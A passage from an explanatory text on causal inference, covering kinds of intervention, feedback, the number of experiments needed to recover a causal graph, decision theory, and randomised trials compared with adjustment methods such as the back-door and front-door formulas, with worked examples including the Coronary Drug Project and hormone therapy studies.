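The random additions are still useful, provided the experimenter compares the right things. An addition I that is independent of Z, and affects Y only through X, can correlate with Y only if X affects Y. In the linear model, Cov(I, Y) / Cov(I, X) equals a exactly. So the income experiment should compare people who received large additions with people who received small ones, rather than comparing rich and poor. Eberhardt and Scheines note how closely this resembles the instrumental variables that economists use. If a random half of hospitals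 run the campaign that raises prescribing from 50% to 60%, recovery is 50% in both halves when the drug is useless. When a = 0.1, it is 56% with the campaign and 55% without it, and dividing the difference by the extra 10 points of prescribing gives back 0.1. (A trial in which some patients ignore their assignment has the same structure.)

Some variables may allow only soft interventions. Eberhardt and Scheines report the philosopher John Campbell's argument that nobody can perform a hard intervention on a mental state. An experimenter can get somebody to believe something, but the new belief will still depend on what that person believed before. If it didn't, we could reasonably doubt that this was still the same person.

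### Interventions chosen in response to a cause

Suppose an administrator takes over prescribing from the doctors but reads the same medical charts. She alone now determines who takes the drug, so the direct arrow from severity to treatment is gone, but severity still affects treatment through her decision, Z → I → X. If she gives the drug to 90% of mild cases and 10% of severe ones, the spurious gap is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, larger than it was under the doctors. If she instead gives it to 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones, the gap is −0.36 and a useless drug looks harmful.

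An irrigation system that waters a field whenever the soil is dry also fully controls the watering. The fields it waters most may still have the worst crops, because drought caused both the extra watering and the poor crops.

Comparing patients of the same severity can fix this. Within each severity group, the administrator's choices are unrelated to recovery as long as she used no other information relevant to it. If she also took into account which patients looked frail, comparisons within each group would be misleading too.

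### Fat-hand interventions

A coin flip does not depend on severity, but it can still affect recovery by more than one route. Suppose it determines who takes a useless pill, and 60% of the treated group recover compared with 50% of the untreated group, because knowing they have taken a pill helps people recover. Both groups contain the same mix of mild and severe cases, so severity no longer confounds the comparison. But the coin flip is now a confounder, because it causes both taking the pill and the expectation that aids recovery. Giving the untreated group an identical dummy pill removes this route by making the expectation the same in both groups.

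Researchers who study what experiments can reveal usually assume that this case doesn't occur. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery from Multiple Interventions over Overlapping Variable Sets* (2014) calls this assumption locality, meaning that a manipulation directly affects only its target and leaves the mechanisms that produce the other variables unchanged.

Sometimes every available manipulation is fat-handed, meaning that it also affects the outcome by another route. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but anything that could move the moon, such as another massive body, might well pull on the oceans too. Woodward argues that the causal claim still makes sense, because we can use Newtonian theory, instead of an experiment, to work out what the tides would do if only the moon's pull changed.

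### Selecting cases after the intervention

An experimenter can satisfy all the conditions and then bring a spurious correlation back by discarding some of the data. Suppose a coin flip assigns 1,000 patients to the useless drug or to no treatment, and each group ends up with 250 mild and 250 severe cases. The drug has unpleasant side effects, and half of the severe patients who take it drop out, while everyone else stays until the end.

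| | Mild cases remaining | Severe cases remaining | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 250 | 125 | 200 + 25 | 60% |
| No drug | 250 | 250 | 200 + 50 | 50% |

The graph is X → S ← Z → Y, where S is whether the patient stays. S is a collider, so analysing only the patients who stayed opens the path between X and Y. If the researchers traced the missing patients, they would find that 50% of each full group had recovered.

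Selecting patients before the coin flip doesn't create a correlation between treatment and severity within the trial. Whatever decides who enrols is not an effect of the treatment, and a randomised X is independent of all its non-descendants jointly, so it is still independent of severity among the enrolled patients. Early selection may still make the result less relevant to people outside the trial.

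### Variables that can be set in more than one way

Doctors once regarded total cholesterol as an important factor in heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts how researchers assigned patients to different diets to raise or lower it. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite.

Total cholesterol combines several kinds of cholesterol, including LDL, which contributes to plaque build-up in the arteries, and HDL, which helps clear it. Suppose a patient's risk score is 0.2 × LDL − 0.1 × HDL, plus a disturbance. Two diets each raise total cholesterol by 10 units, the first by raising LDL and the second by raising HDL. The first diet raises the score by 2, and the second lowers it by 1. If a third of the patients follow the first diet and the rest follow the second, the average effect on the score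 is zero.

Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used this example to introduce what they called ambiguous manipulations. An instruction to set total cholesterol to 200 doesn't determine what happens to its components, and heart disease depends on the components. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) shows that raising the total while leaving the equations for all the parts unchanged produces a contradiction, because the total must equal the sum of the parts. The intervention must therefore disconnect at least one part from its usual causes, but do(total = 200) doesn't specify which.

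Randomising does not help here. Choosing between two diets by coin flip is a valid intervention on diet, and it shows the effect of one diet compared with the other, but it is a mistake to attribute that effect to the total.

One remedy is to replace total cholesterol with LDL and HDL, and another is to specify how people will change the total. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires modellers to state how each intervention on a summary variable is carried out on its components. If doctors only ever prescribe a few diets with comparable effects on LDL and HDL, using total cholesterol in place of both loses less accuracy than if they may prescribe any diet. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), however, suggests that perhaps no causal graph containing only total cholesterol and heart disease is adequate, because an arrow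 in either direction gives wrong predictions for some interventions.

For other variables, it is unclear what setting them would involve. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin held that claims about causes nobody could manipulate even in principle, such as race, are defective or lack a clear meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a variable whose values are lizard, kitten and raven. We can easily write an equation that makes warm-bloodedness depend on this variable, and then set the variable on paper, but we have no coherent idea of what turning a lizard into a kitten would be, so it is hard to know what the equation means.

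### Feedback

The theorem about non-descendants assumes a model without loops. In a system with feedback, replacing a variable's equation may not describe the effect of holding that variable fixed.

Suppose water runs into a tank at 10 litres a minute. It drains through a hole at 2 litres a minute for every centimetre of depth. The level settles at 5 cm, where the outflow equals the inflow. Somebody who had only ever studied settled tanks might describe them with two equations:

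- outflow := inflow
- depth := outflow / 2

These equations are correct for every settled tank, at any rate of inflow, and they contain no loop. If somebody keeps the depth at 8 cm by topping up the tank with a bucket, we model this by replacing the second equation with depth := 8. The model's outflow stays at 10 litres a minute, because outflow is not a descendant of depth in this model. In reality the outflow rises to 16 litres a minute, since deeper water drains faster.

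The first equation was true only because the depth could adjust until the two flows matched. Holding the depth still prevents this, so the equation no longer applies. A model that includes time gives the right answer. In that model, the outflow is always twice the depth, and the depth rises or falls according to the difference between the flows. Holding the depth at 8 replaces the rule for how the depth changes and leaves the rule for the outflow unchanged.

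A brief intervention can also leave a spurious correlation in place. In a hypothetical drug trial, a coin flip determines each patient's first dose, and doctors then adjust the dose every week in response to the patient's condition. The first dose is independent of the severity of the illness, but the total dose over two months is correlated with it because severity influenced all the later doses. To remove that correlation, the experimenter would have to control every dose.

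Feedback also makes it harder to define a direct effect. In *Direct Cause*, Eberhardt asks what should count as the direct effect of x on z if z also affects itself. The answer may depend on how one describes the feedback. He adds that exact cancellations between paths, which researchers usually dismiss as unlikely coincidences, may be more plausible in systems with feedback.

### What even a perfect intervention leaves alone

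Even a perfect intervention on X removes only the spurious dependences that involve X.

If X has two effects, they will correlate in a randomised trial of X. Suppose a drug raises the chance of drowsiness from 10% to 50% and does the same for dry mouth, and that the two side effects are independent both among people who take the drug and among those who don't. If half the patients take the drug, 43% of those with a dry mouth will be drowsy, compared with 24% of those without one. Randomising the drug doesn't prevent this correlation, because the drug is the common cause. Giving everyone the drug would remove it, since the common cause would no longer vary.

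Confounding between other variables also survives. Suppose a trial randomises a drug that lowers blood pressure, and the researchers want to know whether lower blood pressure prevents strokes. Diet may affect both:

drug → blood pressure → stroke, with blood pressure ← diet → stroke

The trial shows how the drug affects blood pressure and strokes. Comparing patients with high and low blood pressure is still observational, because nobody set their blood pressure. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure creates a new spurious correlation between the drug and diet, because both affect blood pressure, making it a collider. A patient whose blood pressure is low without the drug is more likely to have a good diet than one whose blood pressure is equally low with it.

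The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a set of interventions for isolating the direct effect of X on Y. One intervention changes X, and the others hold every variable in the model except X and Y fixed, each independently of the rest. Geneticists do something similar when a second gene takes over if the first fails. Disabling the first gene alone may change nothing, so they keep the second inactive while they vary the first.

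### What cutting arrows hides

A hard intervention removes the arrows into its target, so it can't show what normally causes that target. For example, lighting kerosene under the grill shows how the flame affects the meat, but not whether the knob controls the flame.

Eberhardt and Scheines illustrate this with three variables, where A affects B and both affect C. A researcher who randomises C finds it independent of A and B, as she would if neither affected C. She also sees that A and B are dependent but cannot tell which causes the other. A second experiment that randomises A would show that A affects C.

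Eberhardt and Scheines give these numbers of experiments for discovering the whole graph of N variables when any variable might cause any other. Each number is enough for any graph, and in the worst case no smaller number is enough.

| | One target per experiment | Several targets at once |
|---|---|---|
| Hard interventions | N − 1 | log₂(N) + 1 |
| Soft interventions | N − 1 | 1 |

The logarithm comes from a proof in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012). Randomising exactly one variable in a pair shows whether it directly affects the other. Randomising neither shows whether there is an arrow between them, though not always its direction. Randomising both gives no information about the pair, because it cuts any arrow between them. Each pair therefore needs either one experiment that randomises one member and another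 that randomises neither, or two experiments that randomise each member in turn.

Eight variables can be labelled with the binary numbers from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second uses the second digit and the third uses the third. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for each pair, some experiment randomises exactly one of the two variables. But every experiment randomises variable 111, so none can detect any arrows into it. A fourth round, of observation without randomisation, recovers them. With seven variables, the label 111 is unnecessary and three experiments are enough. For any number of variables N that is not a power of 2, log₂(N) experiments, rounded up, are enough. Randomising one variable at a time would take seven experiments for eight variables.

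Practical limits on how many variables researchers can randomise at once raise the number of experiments needed again. If the limit is k, where k is less than half of N, they need (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂(k) experiments in the worst case. With 16 variables, that is 11 experiments for a limit of two, compared with 15 for a limit of one and 5 for no limit. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2019) describes the related question of how much researchers can learn from a fixed number of experiments, which matters more to a laboratory that can run only a few.

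A researcher needs only one experiment with soft interventions because they leave all the arrows in place and do not interfere with one another. The researcher applies an independent soft intervention to every variable but one. If X and Y are directly connected, the direction of the arrow between them can be found from how I, the intervention on X, relates to Y. If X causes Y, then I correlates with Y. If Y causes X, then X is a collider between I and Y, so I and Y are independent until the researcher conditions on X.

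All four numbers depend on the strong assumptions that there are no unmeasured common causes, there is no feedback, and no two paths cancel exactly. Eberhardt and colleagues also exclude selection bias. The researchers must know exactly which variables are independent, which no finite sample can guarantee. Soft interventions need more data because they require more tests, each of which takes more variables into account.

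Soft interventions are also more vulnerable to hidden common causes. Eberhardt and Scheines present two graphs, each with three variables and a hidden common cause for every pair. Soft interventions on all three variables cannot tell the graphs apart. With two variables and one hidden common cause, soft interventions on both variables reveal the arrow between them. Hard interventions are affected too, because their logarithmic bound fails in the worst case when there are hidden common causes, although each hard intervention still removes confounding of its own target. Eberhardt and Scheines conclude that neither kind of intervention is stronger in general.

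Hard interventions on the observed variables cannot reveal some causes. In one of Eberhardt's examples, r is 80% likely when exactly one of s and w is present, and 20% likely otherwise. If w is unobserved and present half the time, r occurs 50% of the time whichever way an experimenter sets s. Yet the presence of s raises the probability of r by 60 percentage points when w is absent and lowers it by the same amount when w is present.

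Eberhardt's main example has three observed variables, x, y and z, and two hidden ones. In one model x affects z directly, and in the other it does so only through y. Both models give the same probabilities under plain observation and under every hard intervention on one or two of the observed variables. A soft intervention on y that changes a single conditional probability from 0.8 to 0.85 would distinguish them. But this is the probability of y given x and a hidden variable, so an experimenter would have to change how y responds to something she cannot see. Eberhardt points out that one can carry out a hard intervention without knowing what normally causes its target, but that this is generally not guaranteed for soft interventions.

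### Can one equation change alone?

The argument for cutting arrows assumes modularity, which the philosopher Nancy Cartwright disputes in her 2001 paper "Modularity: It Can—and Generally Does—Fail".

One of Cartwright's examples is a carburettor, which mixes fuel and air for an engine. Several causal laws describe what happens inside it, and they depend on the shape of the same chamber, so an engineer who reshapes the chamber to change one law changes others as well. Two quantities might then vary together even if neither affects the other. Cartwright doesn't consider this a strange exception, because efficient designs often use one part for several jobs. Such a device still has causes and effects, so she concludes that being able to change each law separately cannot be part of what causation means.

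Daniel Hausman and Woodward argue that modularity follows from the purpose of structural equations. If each equation describes a distinct mechanism, it should be possible in principle to disrupt one without disrupting the others. If two equations can only change together, the modeller has described one mechanism twice and should rewrite the model, for instance by adding the shape of the chamber as a variable.

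Another reply is that setting a variable need not involve redesigning the mechanism that usually produces it. Somebody could draw fuel out of the chamber with a syringe without changing the chamber's shape. This is enough for the results about do(X = x), which require the other equations to hold only when X is set in this particular way. But Cartwright is right that nothing guarantees such a method exists. In the tank example, the equations describe the system correctly until somebody interferes with it. Researchers who overwrite part of a neural network's internal state face a similar risk.

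Cartwright also calls the interventionist account of causation "operationalist", because it seems to allow causal claims only where one kind of test is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the account concerns what would happen under an intervention, even if nobody could perform it, and that observational data can support such claims. Cartwright further objects that the account relies on a single criterion. The encyclopedia agrees that it does, but replies that she has given no uncontroversial case in which another criterion does better.

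Someone who doubts that an equation can change alone can use "backtracking" reasoning, which keeps every equation and changes the background conditions instead. If the barometer had read low, we would naturally infer that the pressure would have been low and a storm more likely, so the spurious dependence remains. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026) proposes specifying which of these background disturbances may change. If only the barometer's own disturbance may differ, as when its needle sticks, the pressure stays as it was, just as it does under an intervention. If no value of that disturbance could produce a low reading, the question has no answer within the model.

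For a particular experiment, the dispute over modularity is partly empirical, because researchers can compare records from when somebody is setting X with records from when nobody is. But even if one method of setting X passes this check, another may fail it.

### Is a person's own choice an intervention?

An experimenter is usually outside the system she manipulates, but someone deciding whether to smoke is part of it, because the decision may have causes that also affect the outcome.

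Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless, but that a gene found in half the population causes both a craving to smoke and cancer. Of those with the gene, 80% smoke and 8% get cancer. Of those without it, 20% smoke and 2% get cancer. Then 6.8% of smokers get cancer, compared with 3.2% of non-smokers. If researchers made people smoke or abstain at random, the cancer rate would be 5% in both groups.

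Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by what is likely given that she performs it, which here counts against smoking. Under causal decision theory, she judges an act by what it would bring about, so she should smoke if she enjoys it. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argue that much of the dispute between the two camps is misplaced and depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring that event about. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes their suggestion, both sides can calculate expected utility from conditional probabilities, but they disagree about whether the relevant acts are interventions.

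Under Woodward and Hitchcock's conditions, the decision is an intervention if it overrides the craving and has no cause in common with cancer. In that case, 5% is the right figure for both options. If the gene influences the decision itself, the graph is gene → decision → smoking, with another arrow from the gene to cancer. The agent is then like the administrator who reads the charts, because her choice determines whether she smokes but is still evidence about her genes.

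A choice can also lie between these extremes. If half of all people decide by something unrelated to the gene, as if by tossing a coin, and the other half follow their inclinations, then 65% of carriers and 35% of non-carriers smoke, the same rates as in the soft intervention on the drug. Cancer rates are then 5.9% for smokers and 4.1% for non-smokers, so half of the original gap remains.

Schwarz points out that people in an experiment may take a pill because somebody pays them to. The payment is an ordinary cause of their behaviour, but in the model it is part of the disturbance and is independent of how much they care about their health. It can therefore serve as an intervention even though they still choose whether to take the pill.

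The agent may also know things about herself that the statistics don't include. If the gene affects her choice only through a craving she can feel, then once she notices the craving, her decision gives her no further evidence about the gene. Philosophers call this the tickle defence of evidential decision theory. The defence fails if the gene also affects how she deliberates in ways she can't detect.

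Newcomb's problem is a harder case. A highly reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You may also take an open box containing $1,000. Your disposition is a common cause of the prediction and your choice. If you treat your choice as an intervention, the contents of the closed box don't depend on your choice, so you should take both boxes. But if you treat your choice as an ordinary effect of your disposition, taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the $1 million is inside.

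Stern (2019) notes in *Decision and Intervention* that Glymour and Meek trace the disagreement to whether an agent should see herself as intervening, but do not settle that question. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock uses graphical models to extend Glymour and Meek's proposal that causal decision theory is a theory about interventions.

A researcher studying other people's choices has to treat them as observations rather than interventions, even if people made them freely, unless she knows that nothing influenced both the choices and the outcome.

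## Randomised trials compared with statistical adjustment

If a coin flip decides who takes a drug and every patient complies, the flip is a hard intervention, and it removes confounding even by causes nobody has measured. Without a trial, researchers have to adjust for confounders statistically, which requires knowing or assuming what the confounders are. For some treatments, researchers have used both trials and statistical adjustment and compared the results.

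### What a coin flip guarantees

*Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), reprinted from his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*, describes a test for a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. She tastes eight cups, four of each kind, and sorts them into two groups of four. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so somebody who cannot taste the difference should have a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly.

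That figure could easily be wrong. If all the milk-first cups contained sugar and the others had none, she might sort the cups by sweetness and get them all right half the time, even if she couldn't taste whether the milk was poured first. Sugar is easy to leave out, but cups also differ in thickness, and tea in strength and temperature, and Fisher thought it impossible even to list every such difference.

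He solved this by choosing the milk-first cups at random. Suppose the other differences between the cups are already fixed and guarantee that she picks one particular set of four. Random assignment gives that set exactly one chance in 70 of being the milk-first set. The same is true of any other set she might pick, so the figure is correct however much the cups differ. An experimenter could still spoil the test after the assignment, for example by serving the milk-first cups hotter.

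Random assignment still leaves chance differences between the two groups. Suppose an experimenter has 10 mild and 10 severe cases and picks 10 of the 20 patients at random to take a drug. There is an 18% chance that one group will get at least seven of the mild cases. The share of mild cases will typically differ between the groups by about 23 percentage points (one standard deviation). In the earlier example, a mild illness added 60 points to the chance of recovery, so an imbalance of this size would shift the difference in recovery rates by about 14 points, more than the drug's 10-point effect. With 1,000 patients, the typical shift is about 2 points.

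Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, write the difference between the groups as the average effect of the treatment plus the net imbalance in every other cause. The imbalance would average zero if the trial were repeated endlessly, but randomisation does not limit its size in any single trial. Senn (2020), in *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness*, also argues that a difference between randomised groups need not be due to the treatment. The statistical analysis allows for this, so he does not regard it as a defect of trials. If 60% of 500 treated patients and 50% of 500 untreated patients recover, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 percentage points, which already allows for chance imbalances in severity and in causes that nobody has thought of.

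### Only the assignment is random

The Coronary Drug Project tested several drugs on men who had survived a heart attack. It randomly assigned 1,103 men to clofibrate, which lowers blood lipids, and 2,789 to a placebo. After five years 20.0% of the clofibrate group and 20.9% of the placebo group had died, a difference well within chance. In 1980 the investigators separated the men who had taken at least 80% of their prescribed pills from those who had taken fewer. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives these death rates, which leave out a small number of the men:

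| Assigned to | Took at least 80% | Took less than 80% | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 19.4% |

The clofibrate row on its own would suggest that the drug saves lives if people actually take it. But the placebo row shows an even larger gap, and an inert pill can hardly have prevented those deaths. The men who took their pills must have differed from the others in some way that affected survival. The trial had randomised which pills each man received, but whether he took them was up to him:

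assignment → treatment taken ← health and habits → survival

Other trials have found the same pattern. In a large aspirin trial, about 22% of poor adherers died in both the aspirin and placebo groups, compared with 6.1% of good adherers on aspirin and 5.1% on placebo. Simpson, Eurich and colleagues (2006) pooled many studies in *A meta-analysis of the association between adherence to drug therapy and mortality*. They found that the odds of dying for good adherers to a placebo were 0.56 times those for poor adherers, almost the same as the 0.55 for real drugs. Careful pill-takers may look after themselves in other ways, or a new illness may both stop people taking pills and shorten their lives. The reasons are unclear, according to the James Lind Library.

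When some participants don't take their assigned treatment, trialists usually compare everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the placebo, whatever they took. This is called intention-to-treat analysis. Joseph Bell used it in a 1941 trial of a whooping cough vaccine because he saw no way to single out the vaccinated children without losing the randomness of the groups. The method keeps the randomised groups intact, but it measures the effect of being assigned a treatment, which is usually smaller than the effect of taking it.

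Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to a drug and 100 to no drug. In the drug group 80 patients take it, of whom 50 recover, and 20 refuse, of whom 8 recover. Nobody in the other group can get the drug, and 50 of them recover. We can then calculate several things:

- The effect of assignment is 58% − 50% = 8 points.
- Comparing takers with refusers gives 62.5% − 40% = 22.5 points, which mixes the drug's effect with whatever made people refuse.
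- The untreated group should also contain about 20 would-be refusers, 8 of whom recover. So 42 of its 80 would-be takers recovered without the drug, compared with 50 of 80 who had it. The effect on people willing to take the drug is therefore 10 points, provided that assignment itself does nothing for those who refuse.
- If everyone had to take the drug, the 20 refusers might all recover or none might. The overall recovery rate would be between 50% and 70%, so the effect on the whole population is somewhere between 0 and 20 points.

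Pearl made the general point in 1995 that when compliance is imperfect, a trial usually gives only a range for a treatment's effect in the whole population. An exact figure requires a further assumption, such as that the drug works equally well for everyone.

Researchers can also try to adjust for the differences between good and poor adherers. The 1980 investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, and the placebo gap only fell from 13.1 to 9.4 points. Many trialists took this as proof that such adjustment could not work. Murray and Hernán (2016) disagree in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*. The original analysis had counted a man as taking no pills whenever he missed a visit, and men close to death missed more visits. It also left out illnesses that developed during the trial, because no method for including them existed yet. Murray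 and Hernán carried forward each man's last recorded adherence and reweighted the men according to how likely their adherence was, given their health up to that point. In their analysis, the gap was 11.0 points before adjustment, 7.0 after adjusting for the starting characteristics, and 2.5 after adjusting for later health as well (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0).

Two years later, Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, took the timing of deaths into account and reduced the gap to 0.01 points. They conclude that adjustment largely removes the gap. However, the interval around this estimate runs from −12.2 to 13.2, which includes the 9.4-point gap from the 1980 analysis. Even before adjustment, the interval around their 9.6-point gap included zero. The 2016 result is therefore better evidence that the adjustment worked. Both checks were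 possible only because a placebo's true effect on mortality is presumably zero, whereas for a real drug nobody knows what the adjusted answer should be.

### The back-door criterion

Pearl's back-door criterion states when adjusting for a set of variables Z is enough to find the effect of X on Y from observational data:

- no variable in Z is a descendant of X;
- Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y.

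If both hold, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summing over the values of z.

This is the formula from the drug example, where Z was the only parent of X. In general, Z does not have to include every parent of X, some of which may be unknown, as long as it blocks the paths through them.

When the drug adds 10 points to everyone's chance of recovery (a = 0.1), a researcher who only has the doctors' records would see this:

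| | Took the drug | Recovered | Did not take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Severe | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 390 (78%) | 500 | 160 (32%) |

Half of all patients have a mild illness, so P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60, and P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50. These match the earlier rates under intervention, but the researcher calculated them without treating anyone.

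The calculation depends on measuring severity accurately. Suppose the records misclassify a random 10% of patients, listing mild cases as severe and severe ones as mild. The same formula then gives an effect of 27 points. The raw gap is 46 points and the true effect is 10, so nearly half of the spurious part remains after adjustment. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error around 27 without moving the estimate closer to 10.

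### The front-door formula

Sometimes we cannot measure the confounder but can measure a variable through which X affects Y. In Pearl's example of smoking, tar and cancer, an unobserved genotype affects both smoking and cancer, so we cannot adjust for it. We can instead estimate the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer separately, then combine them to find the effect of smoking on cancer.

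Suppose half the population smokes, 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs, and cancer rates are as follows (all numbers are invented).

| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 15% | 10% |
| Non-smokers | 7% | 2% |

Overall, 14.5% of smokers and 2.5% of non-smokers get cancer, a gap of 12 points.

The effect of smoking on tar needs no adjustment, because the only back-door path between them, smoking ← genotype → cancer ← tar, contains a collider. If everyone were made to smoke, 90% of people would have tar in their lungs, and if nobody were allowed to, 10% would. Tar and cancer do have an open back-door path, tar ← smoking ← genotype → cancer, but adjusting for smoking blocks it. If everyone had tar in their lungs, the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 7% = 11%, and if nobody did, it would be 6%. The cancer rate would therefore be 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 6% = 10.5%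 if everyone smoked and 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 6% = 6.5% if nobody did. Smoking accounts for 4 of the 12 points and the genotype for the other 8.

In symbols, with X for smoking, Z for tar and Y for cancer,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z | x) Σ P(y | x′, z) P(x′),

where the outer sum is over z and the inner one is over x′, which runs through all the values of X.

The formula requires that smoking causes cancer only through tar, that the genotype affects tar only through smoking, and that nothing else confounds either step. If smoking also caused cancer in another way, the formula would omit that part of the effect. Few real cases clearly meet these conditions, and Pearl presents the formula as useful to someone who already believes they hold.

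### What do-calculus adds

Pearl's do-calculus can derive the back-door and front-door formulas, among others. It has three rules for rewriting a probability that contains do. One allows us to add or drop an observation that makes no difference to Y. Another allows us to replace do(z) with the observation z if no back-door path from Z to Y is open. The last allows us to drop do(z) if setting Z has no effect on Y. In each case we check d-separation in the causal graph after deleting certain arrows. If applying the rules removes every do, the result is a formula for the effect that uses only observational data. In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the rules could find every such formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus* credits Huang and Valtorta, and independently Shpitser and Pearl, with proving in 2006 that they can. So if the rules cannot remove the do, no amount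 of observational data will determine the effect without assumptions beyond the graph. The simplest such case is an arrow from X to Y together with an unmeasured common cause of both, because any part of the dependence might come from the common cause.

Pearl also used the rules to combine experiments with observation. If researchers cannot randomise a variable such as cholesterol, they may be able to randomise something that affects it, such as diet. Randomising diet identifies the effect of cholesterol on heart disease if diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol and researchers can correct for the remaining confounding between cholesterol and heart disease, for instance by measuring a variable that lies between them on the causal path.

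Software can now carry out these derivations, but researchers still have to estimate every probability in the resulting formula. *Scalable and Versatile Identification for Hierarchical Structural Causal Models* (Aiad, Drali and colleagues, 2026) presents such software for data on pupils grouped into classes and applies it to Project STAR, a randomised trial of class sizes in Tennessee. The paper reports that getting a usable answer required checking the numerical stability of the estimates as well as deriving the formula.

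### Adjusting for the wrong variables

Adjusting for every variable in a data set can add bias, even in a randomised trial. Suppose a coin flip decides which of 1,000 patients get a drug that lowers fever but has no effect on recovery. The treated and untreated groups each have 250 mild and 250 severe cases, and both groups have a 50% recovery rate. After a week, fever remains in 40% of severe and 10% of mild cases with the drug, and in 80% of severe and 20% of mild cases without it.

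An analyst who compares only patients without a fever finds that 56% of those on the drug recover, compared with 68% of those not on it. Untreated patients without a fever probably had a mild illness, while treated patients may have lost their fever because of the drug. Among patients who still have a fever, the recovery rate is 32% in both groups. Averaged over patients with and without a fever, the useless drug appears to reduce recovery by 7.5 percentage points. Fever is a consequence of X and also a collider between X and severity, so the back-door criterion excludes it. If the drug helped people recover by lowering their fever, comparing patients with the same fever would also hide that benefit.

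Textbooks have often warned against any use of variables that the treatment affects. Pearl pointed out that the front-door formula is an exception, since it uses tar, which is a consequence of smoking. But the formula uses tar in two separate stages, and comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same amount of tar would give the wrong answer.

A variable that precedes the treatment can cause trouble as well. One of Pearl's graphs contains a variable C that affects both X and Y, so an analyst has to adjust for it. But C is also a collider on another path:

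X ← A ← B → C ← D → E → Y

Adjusting for C alone blocks the confounding that C causes but opens this path. Adjusting for C together with either A or E blocks both, without the need to measure B or D.

Even adjusting for a variable that affects only X can increase the bias if a confounder is unmeasured. In the linear model from earlier, the spurious part of the slope was cb Var(Z) / Var(X), which was 0.24 when U had a variance of 21. Suppose 20 of those 21 units come from a measured cause of X that has no other connection with Y. Holding that cause fixed reduces the variance of X from 25 to 5, and the spurious part rises to 1.2, because the variation due to the confounder is now a larger share of the variation in X.

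### Hormone therapy and heart disease

By the 1990s many doctors believed that hormone therapy after menopause protected women's hearts. Much of the evidence came from cohort studies, which follow people over time without assigning treatments. In 2000, Grodstein and colleagues reported on 70,533 women in the Nurses' Health Study, which had followed American nurses since 1976. After adjustment for known risk factors, current hormone users had a 39% lower risk of a major coronary event than women who had never used hormones.

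The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. Its investigators stopped the trial early in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up. The rate of coronary heart disease was 29% higher in the hormone group, with a confidence interval from 2% to 63%. A parallel trial of oestrogen alone, in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, found no clear effect on coronary heart disease.

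Confounding is the obvious explanation, since hormone users tended to be healthier and better off. The studies also compared different groups of women. In the trial, the extra risk was greatest in the first year of treatment. A cohort study that compares current users with non-users contains few women in that first year, and it misses women who started, had a heart attack and stopped. This resembles the drug trial in which severe cases dropped out.

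Prentice and colleagues tested these explanations in 2005 on 53,054 women whom the Women's Health Initiative had followed without assigning them a treatment. After adjustment for age alone, the risk ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39% to 48% lower than in the trial. After further adjustment for other confounders and for the time since a woman started treatment, the ratios were similar to the trial's, although some difference remained for stroke.

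Hernán and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as if it were a series of trials, comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. Coronary risk was 42% higher among starters in the first two years and 4% lower over the whole period. They attributed most of the remaining disagreement with the trial to differences in the length of follow-up and in how long after the menopause women began treatment. The estimated risk was 16% lower in women who started within ten years of the menopause and 12% higher in those who started later, but chance could account for the difference, so it is less clear whether hormones protect women who start early.

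These reanalyses show that a better design could have brought the cohort studies much closer to the trial, but not that researchers would have chosen that design without knowing the trial's result.

### Drug trials and insurance records

The RCT-DUPLICATE project tried to answer that objection by settling its methods before looking at outcomes. Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) selected 32 drug trials and imitated each one using American insurance claims. They applied the trial's entry criteria as closely as the records allowed, and compared people who had just started one treatment with similar people who had just started another.

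The correlation between the trial results and their observational imitations was 0.82. The observational estimate fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval in 66% of cases, and the two agreed on statistical significance in 75%. Some disagreement is expected by chance, even between identical trials. Repeating a trial at the same size would give an estimate inside the original interval about 83% of the time.

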